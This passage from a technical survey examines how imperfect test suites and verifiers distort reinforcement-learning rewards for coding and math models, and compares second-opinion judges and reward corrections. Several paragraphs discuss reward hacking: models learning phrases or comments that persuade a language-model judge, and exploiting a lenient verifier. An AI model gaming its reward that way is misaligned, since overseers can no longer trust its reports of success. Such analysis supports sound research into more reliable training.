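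The budget also affects later measurements. Chambon and colleagues remove known-correct programs that fail the filtered tests from their pool of correct solutions. That is right for train/20, but if the tests were wrong, removing the programs also removes the evidence of the error. ρ_FN measured later on the remaining pool would be close to zero. A valid measurement needs some known-correct programs that were not used to build or filter the suite.

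### Training with the new suites

Both new suites led to somewhat better models than the older tests. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests, and evaluated the models on 105 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeed (pass@1) and the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts (pass@10).

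| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

He and colleagues conclude that the TACO tests made the model worse, but the drop is only 1.5 points on 105 problems and could easily be chance. The gain of 7.6 points in pass@10 over the TACO run is more convincing, though it amounts to about eight problems.

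*CodeContests+* compared the old and new tests by training a 32-billion-parameter model with each, using DAPO's version of GRPO. The new tests raised the LiveCodeBench score from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. Both runs used the same problems, all chosen so that the new tests had ρ_FN and ρ_FP of at most 10%. Part of the gain may therefore come from using known submissions to find and remove problems on which the new tests were less accurate.

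Neither experiment isolates false negatives. HardTests improved on the two older suites by an average of 11.0 points in recall and 11.2 points in precision, so the comparison with TACO changes both kinds of error. *CodeContests+* also added both checkers and validators, which mainly reduce false negatives, and harder inputs, which mainly reduce false positives. DAPO may also have hidden some of the harm from old tests that reject every correct program, because it discards groups whose rewards are all equal.

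Ye and colleagues report gains of 3% to 5% on several benchmarks with tests they generated, but this result gives even less information about rejections of correct programs. They measure a suite's quality by the share of incorrect programs it detects, so a suite that rejected every program would score 100%.

A result from Chambon and colleagues suggests that a lower ρ_FP alone doesn't guarantee a better model. They trained three models on about 1,000 of their filtered problems, with and without the additional correctness tests. All three scored lower on LiveCodeBench with the extra tests (42.6% vs. 44.2%, 50.7% vs. 52.7%, and 55.3% vs. 56.4%). These differences are about as large as the variation they found between repeated runs, so the tests may have had no effect. Alternatively, new false negatives may have cancelled out the benefit of fewer false positives.

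HardTests already contains the test suites needed for a cleaner experiment. On programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the suite with only model-written inputs has almost the same ρ_FN as the full suite (7.7% versus 8.3%) but much lower precision (42% versus 79%). Training the same model on each suite would nearly isolate the effect of false positives. If that effect were much smaller than the gap between TACO and HardTests, false negatives would likely explain the rest of the gap.

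### Choosing between two suites with the same J

Suppose a developer has two test suites for the same problems. The strict suite has ρ_FN = 0.30 and ρ_FP = 0.05, and the lenient suite has ρ_FN = 0.05 and ρ_FP = 0.30. J is 0.65 for both. The table shows the results of running each suite on 200 programs. The last column is J/σ, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong programs under GRPO.

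| True pass rate | Suite | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Strict | 14 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 2.04 |
| 10% | Lenient | 19 of 20 | 54 of 180 | 1.35 |
| 90% | Strict | 126 of 180 | 1 of 20 | 1.35 |
| 90% | Lenient | 171 of 180 | 6 of 20 | 2.04 |

The strict suite is better on hard problems, because most programs the lenient suite rewards there are wrong (54 of 73), while the lenient suite is better on easy problems, because most programs the strict suite rejects there are correct (also 54 of 73). This matches the earlier result for random errors at equal J. A developer could use stricter tests for problems the model rarely solves and prioritize removing false negatives on problems it usually solves.

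That advice assumes the errors are random, and J doesn't show whether they are. Suppose the strict suite has a ρ_FN of 0.30 because 30% of the problems lack a checker and their tests reject every correct program, while the tests for the other problems reject none. J is then 0.95 on the sound problems and −0.05 on the broken ones. The developer can find the broken problems by running a few known-correct programs and then drop them or add checkers, after which the strict suite is clearly better at any pass rate. The lenient suite is harder to repair if its false positives come from small inputs that let slow programs pass, because it needs new, larger inputs, each of which could reject correct programs.

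J also depends on whose programs the developer uses to measure it. He et al. found that 14.9% of the wrong human programs failed because they were too slow, compared with 30.0% of the wrong programs written by the three language models. A suite without large inputs will therefore look better on human submissions than it is for training. False-negative rates also depend on who wrote the programs. In their table, HardTests rejects a smaller share of correct programs from GPT-4o than from humans, while TACO rejects a larger share. Human submissions are good enough for finding broken problems, but to estimate the error rates that matter in training, a developer should also get the original judge's verdicts on a sample of the model's own programs. He et al. found this too slow for computing rewards, but each sample needs to be judged only once.

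## Correcting the verdict or the gradient during training

A developer who has measured a verifier's error rates can also use them while the model trains, without changing the tests. Some researchers adjust the rewards with a formula based on ρ_FN and ρ_FP. Others ask a second judge to re-examine rejected answers, or switch to an error-free verifier at some training steps. Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from mathematics, where the verdict depends on one short final answer.

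### A second opinion on rejected answers

*TinyV* adds a second judge to Prime Verifier, a rule-based program that compares a model's final answer with the answer key. Such programs can reject "k < −5" because the key gives the same range as an interval, (−∞, −5). In a set of 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier had rejected, two large language models agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. (The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't ρ_FN.)

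Large models are too slow and expensive to review every rejection during training. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters, also called TinyV, on 159,000 examples that large models had labelled. TinyV reads the question, the answer key and the answer from the model being trained, then outputs "True" or "False" without reasoning first, because a version that reasoned took too long. The training software calls TinyV only after Prime Verifier rejects an answer, which adds about 6% to the cost of training.

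For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the improvement in average score came from one of the four benchmarks, 250 problems whose answers are hard to verify. Accuracy on that benchmark rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while the average over the other three rose by only 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 6.4 points on the hard-to-verify set and 1.6 on the others. The training questions favoured the method, because the researchers picked 5,000 that were prone to false negatives. But the comparison may understate the gain, because they graded the other three benchmarks with Prime Verifier, which gives no credit for correct answers in forms it doesn't recognize.

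In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use TinyV more sparingly. To estimate ρ_FN, they send it about 10% of rejected answers, chosen at random (they call this an appeal). Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and TinyV overturns 10 of the 60 rejections it reviews. That suggests about 100 false negatives among all 600 rejections, so the estimate is 100 / (100 + 400), or 20%. A running average tracks the rate as the model changes. In runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this took about 8,000 calls to TinyV, covering 8% to 9% of all answers.

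The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column adds a formula called the forward correction, explained below.

| Model | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
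| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Appeals alone did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models. Reviewing a tenth of the rejections can restore only about a tenth of the lost rewards, which explains why there was no large gain but not why there was a loss. The combination in the last column did best on single attempts, but when each model had eight attempts per problem, the combination's lead over the plain checker disappeared for two of the four. Cai and colleagues write in one appendix that a successful appeal in the combined method restores the reward, but in another that it is used only to estimate ρ_FN.

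### Judging programs instead of final answers

For a mathematics problem, the second judge only has to decide whether two short expressions mean the same thing. A judge of a failed program has to work out what the failed assertion requires and whether the task statement or the repository determines that requirement. It also has to check the rest of the program, because a patch can fail an unfair test and still be wrong, as most of the patches Zhang and colleagues re-graded were. *TinyV* leaves software engineering to future work.

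A simple calculation shows how accurate such a judge must be. Suppose it reviews every rejection, and overturns a share s of the rejections of correct programs and a share f of the rejections of wrong ones. ρ_FN then falls by s × ρ_FN, and ρ_FP rises by f × (1 − ρ_FP), so the change in J is

ΔJ = s × ρ_FN − f × (1 − ρ_FP)

Suppose the tests accept no wrong programs and the judge catches 90% of the false negatives. If ρ_FN is 50%, J improves as long as the judge overturns fewer than 45% of the justified rejections. If ρ_FN is 5%, the limit is 4.5%. A mediocre judge can therefore improve a very bad verifier but will make a fairly good one worse. For example, if half of 1,000 programs are correct and ρ_FN is 5%, the tests reject 25 correct programs and 500 wrong ones. A judge that overturns 80% of the false negatives and 10% of the justified rejections restores 20 correct programs but also rewards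 50 wrong ones.

El Mansouri and colleagues measured the error rates of an off-the-shelf reward model that scores programs without running them. They took a set of correct solutions and inserted bugs into half of them, so they knew which programs were wrong. The model accepted 53% of the wrong programs and rejected 23% of the correct ones. An agent that reads the tests and runs commands should do much better, but it would also need far more compute than TinyV.

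Training can also increase f, because a model earns rewards by persuading the judge. Cai and colleagues cite findings that language-model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with "Let's solve this problem step by step". Egashira and colleagues cite research on math problems in which model-based verifiers judged a fixed set of answers more accurately than rule-based ones, but were easier to exploit and produced worse models when used in training. A coding model might learn to add comments claiming that its patch fully resolves the issue.

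Such an exploit could do more damage than the false negatives the judge was meant to fix. A phrase that sways the judge works on every task and can be rewarded at every training step, whereas an over-specified test affects only one task. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the verifier that accepted answers close to the correct one was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50.

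For over-specified tests, a developer can limit this risk by having the judge assess the assertion instead of the program. The judge then never sees the model's patches, so the model's comments can't influence it. One decision also covers all later samples, because an assertion that demands an unstated detail is unfair to every program that lacks it. The judge is auditing the task during training instead of before it, so it needs to examine only the assertions that fail programs.

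### Correcting the reward for average errors

The remaining methods leave each verdict as it is and adjust the numbers that training computes from it. As shown earlier, if errors are random, the average reward is

E[reward | c] = ρ_FP + J × c

where c is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Solving for c suggests a corrected reward:

r̂ = (reward − ρ_FP) / J

The corrected reward averages (ρ_FP + J × c − ρ_FP) / J, which equals c. It is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many verdicts it averages 1 for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones, as it would if the verifier made no errors. Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction, and El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula.

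With ρ_FN = 0.25 and ρ_FP = 0.10, J is 0.65. An accepted program then gets a corrected reward of 0.90 / 0.65, or about +1.38, and a rejected one gets −0.10 / 0.65, or about −0.15. A correct program passes 75% of the time, so its average reward is 0.75 × 1.38 − 0.25 × 0.15, which is 1. A wrong program passes 10% of the time, and its average reward is 0.

When J is small, the formula produces very noisy rewards, and a small mistake in the estimated error rates changes them a lot. With ρ_FP = 0.4 and ρ_FN = 0.5, J is 0.1, and the two corrected rewards are +6 and −4. They still average 1 for correct programs and 0 for incorrect ones.

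### Why normalization cancels the correction

Standard GRPO undoes this correction completely. The corrected reward multiplies the original by a = 1/J and adds b = −ρ_FP/J. When every reward in a group changes this way, with a positive, the mean and standard deviation become

mean(r̂) = a × mean(r) + b

std(r̂) = a × std(r)

The advantage, ignoring the tiny constant ε, is then

(r̂_i − mean(r̂)) / std(r̂) = a × (r_i − mean(r)) / (a × std(r)) = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

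The advantages are the same as before the correction. If two of eight programs pass, for instance, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.67, but the advantages are still +1.73 for the programs that pass and −0.58 for those that fail.

Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so the factor 1/J remains. But if a developer uses one pair of error rates for the whole training set, every advantage grows by the same factor. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The correction does matter when training includes a KL penalty, because verifier errors reduce the weight of the rewards relative to the penalty, and the correction restores it on average.

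Cai and colleagues avoid the cancellation by dividing by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's own standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues use no divisor with Dr. GRPO. For GRPO, they divide by √Z, where Z estimates the variance that the rewards would have without verifier errors:

Z = Var(r̂) − [p̂ × ρ_FN × (1 − ρ_FN) + (1 − p̂) × ρ_FP × (1 − ρ_FP)] / J²

Here p̂ is the mean of the corrected rewards, which estimates the true pass rate. The second term is the variance that errors are expected to add. With two of eight programs accepted and the rates above, Z is about 0.24, and the advantages become +2.35 and −0.78.

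In a small group, the estimate can be badly wrong. If seven of the eight programs pass, p̂ is 1.19, an impossible pass rate, and Z is −0.19. The algorithm then replaces Z with a small positive constant. Advantages grow as this constant shrinks, so the single rejected program could receive a very large penalty, even though it is probably correct in a group with so many passes.

### What the corrected rewards achieved

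With Dr. GRPO, the correction improved accuracy in every experiment El Mansouri and colleagues ran with artificial errors. These results are for GSM8K and MATH:

| Model and benchmark | ρ_FP, ρ_FN | Without errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
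| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

Most runs recovered only part of the loss, but Llama-3.2-1B finished 5.3 points above its error-free run, even though the correction can at best reproduce error-free rewards on average. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Chance differences between runs could also explain the result, and the tables don't show how much repeated runs vary.

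The experiments with GRPO give some idea of that variation. In one comparison, correcting the rewards without using √Z lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%. El Mansouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the method needs both parts. But by the argument above, this correction leaves the advantages unchanged, so the 3.7-point drop must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. Using √Z as well gave gains of 2.2 to 2.8 points over uncorrected training in each of three comparisons, but each gain is smaller than that drop.

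The method also requires measured error rates. To measure these for learned judges, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems and altered half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. On GSM8K, correcting for the measured rates raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On APPS, a set of coding problems, they used the reward model described above instead of tests, and the correction raised one model from 9.0% to 10.5% and another from 8.6% to 8.7%.

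### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues also propose a correction that needs only ρ_FN. It replaces advantages with a weight of ρ_FN for each accepted program and ρ_FN − 1 for each rejected one. With ρ_FN = 0.25, the weights are +0.25 and −0.75. A correct program then has an average weight of 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75, which is 0. If ρ_FP is 0.10, a wrong program averages 0.10 × 0.25 − 0.90 × 0.75, or −0.65, which is −J. Training therefore makes wrong programs less likely. Correct programs become more likely even though their average weight is zero, because probabilities must add up to one.

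The two weights differ by 1, as the original rewards do, so the forward correction amounts to subtracting the constant 1 − ρ_FN from every reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a constant does not change the average direction of the gradient, though it can affect individual updates. Subtracting the group mean would remove the constant, so they skip that step by default.

The forward correction produces updates even from groups with equal rewards. If the tests reject all eight programs in a group, GRPO gives each program an advantage of 0, while the forward correction gives each one −0.75. The resulting updates average to zero over everything the model might write, but in a group of eight they add noise. Tasks with impossible tests would produce such groups every time.

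In Cai and colleagues' experiments, both corrections clearly beat uncorrected training, but the corrected runs also changed how training normalizes rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error rates. A fairer control would use the new normalization with both error rates set to zero. Cai and colleagues came close to this control when they deliberately supplied wrong rates. The backward correction still worked well when the rates were too low, and the forward correction's results hardly changed. This suggests that the exact rates matter little and that much of the benefit may come from the new normalization.

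### Which program did the test treat unfairly?

All these formulas receive one bit per program, pass or fail, so they treat all rejected programs in a group alike. In the pandas group examined earlier, two of the eight samples passed with the project's exact warning, and four failed only because their warning was worded differently. The table shows the result of applying each method to this group at the same rates as before, ρ_FN = 0.25 and ρ_FP = 0.10, assuming that those four are correct and the other two are wrong.

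| Method | Two with the exact warning | Four with another warning | Two wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, uncorrected | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Dr. GRPO, backward correction | +1.15 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| GRPO with √Z | +2.35 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Forward correction | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Dr. GRPO after a judge restores the four | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

Only the second opinion separates the four correct programs from the two wrong ones. The backward correction and √Z strengthen the push towards the exact warning.

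Using the task's own error rate makes this worse. If the test rejects four of six correct programs and accepts no wrong ones, ρ_FN is 0.67 and J is 0.33. The backward correction then triples the advantages to +2.25 and −0.75. The six correct programs average +0.25, the same as with an error-free verifier, but the gap in advantage between the two wordings grows from 1 to 3. If a test rejects every program, J is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

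Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains whenever errors depend on what the model wrote, and recommend combining their method with a better verifier then. They also tested the corrections with a verifier that rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and always gave the same verdict for the same answer to the same question. Average accuracy was 20.3% before training. After training, it was 17.6% without a correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

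Those errors recur, but they are much milder than the ones an over-specified test causes. Even in the worst formats, more than half of the correct answers passed, and rewording a rejected answer could change the verdict.

Estimating ρ_FN from appeals is also harder for code, because the estimate assumes that every accepted answer is correct, and tests can accept wrong programs. The lowest share of wrong patches that Zhang and colleagues found among distinct passing patches on audited tasks was 26%. In the earlier example, the checker accepted 400 answers and rejected about 100 correct ones. If 26% of the accepted answers were wrong, only 296 would be correct, and ρ_FN would be 100/396, or 25%, instead of 20%.

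### Alternating with a true verifier

If an error-free verifier takes too many resources to run at every step, using it occasionally may still help. In their arithmetic tasks, Egashira and colleagues used the true verifier at every tenth or every second step and a faulty one the rest of the time. They tested this on false positives that had stopped models from improving or made them collapse.

Where accuracy had only levelled off too early, using the true verifier at every tenth step fixed most of the problem. Where accuracy had collapsed, this slowed the decline only slightly, and preventing the collapse required the true verifier at every second step. The models usually kept the behaviour that the faulty verifier rewarded and combined it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so its steps provided no gradient and the models learned only from the true verifier.

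Egashira and colleagues didn't test alternation on false negatives, but the way GRPO works suggests that if a test rejects every correct program, only the steps with the true verifier would provide a useful gradient for that task. For the pandas task, the true verifier would reward all clear warnings equally, so those steps wouldn't penalize alternatives to the project's sentence. They also wouldn't push the model away from that sentence, since it is correct too, and the other steps would still favour it.

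Alternation also depends on training returning to each task often. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, each SWE-Gym task came up only two or three times. If a true verifier were used at every tenth step, a task would have a 19% to 27% chance of being checked by it at least once.

For contest problems, the original site's judge could play this role at occasional steps, but repository tasks have no such judge. The closest substitute is a careful review by engineers or strong models. Because an over-specified test rejects correct programs for the same reason every time, reviewing each task once before training is a better use of that effort than reviewing it repeatedly during training.
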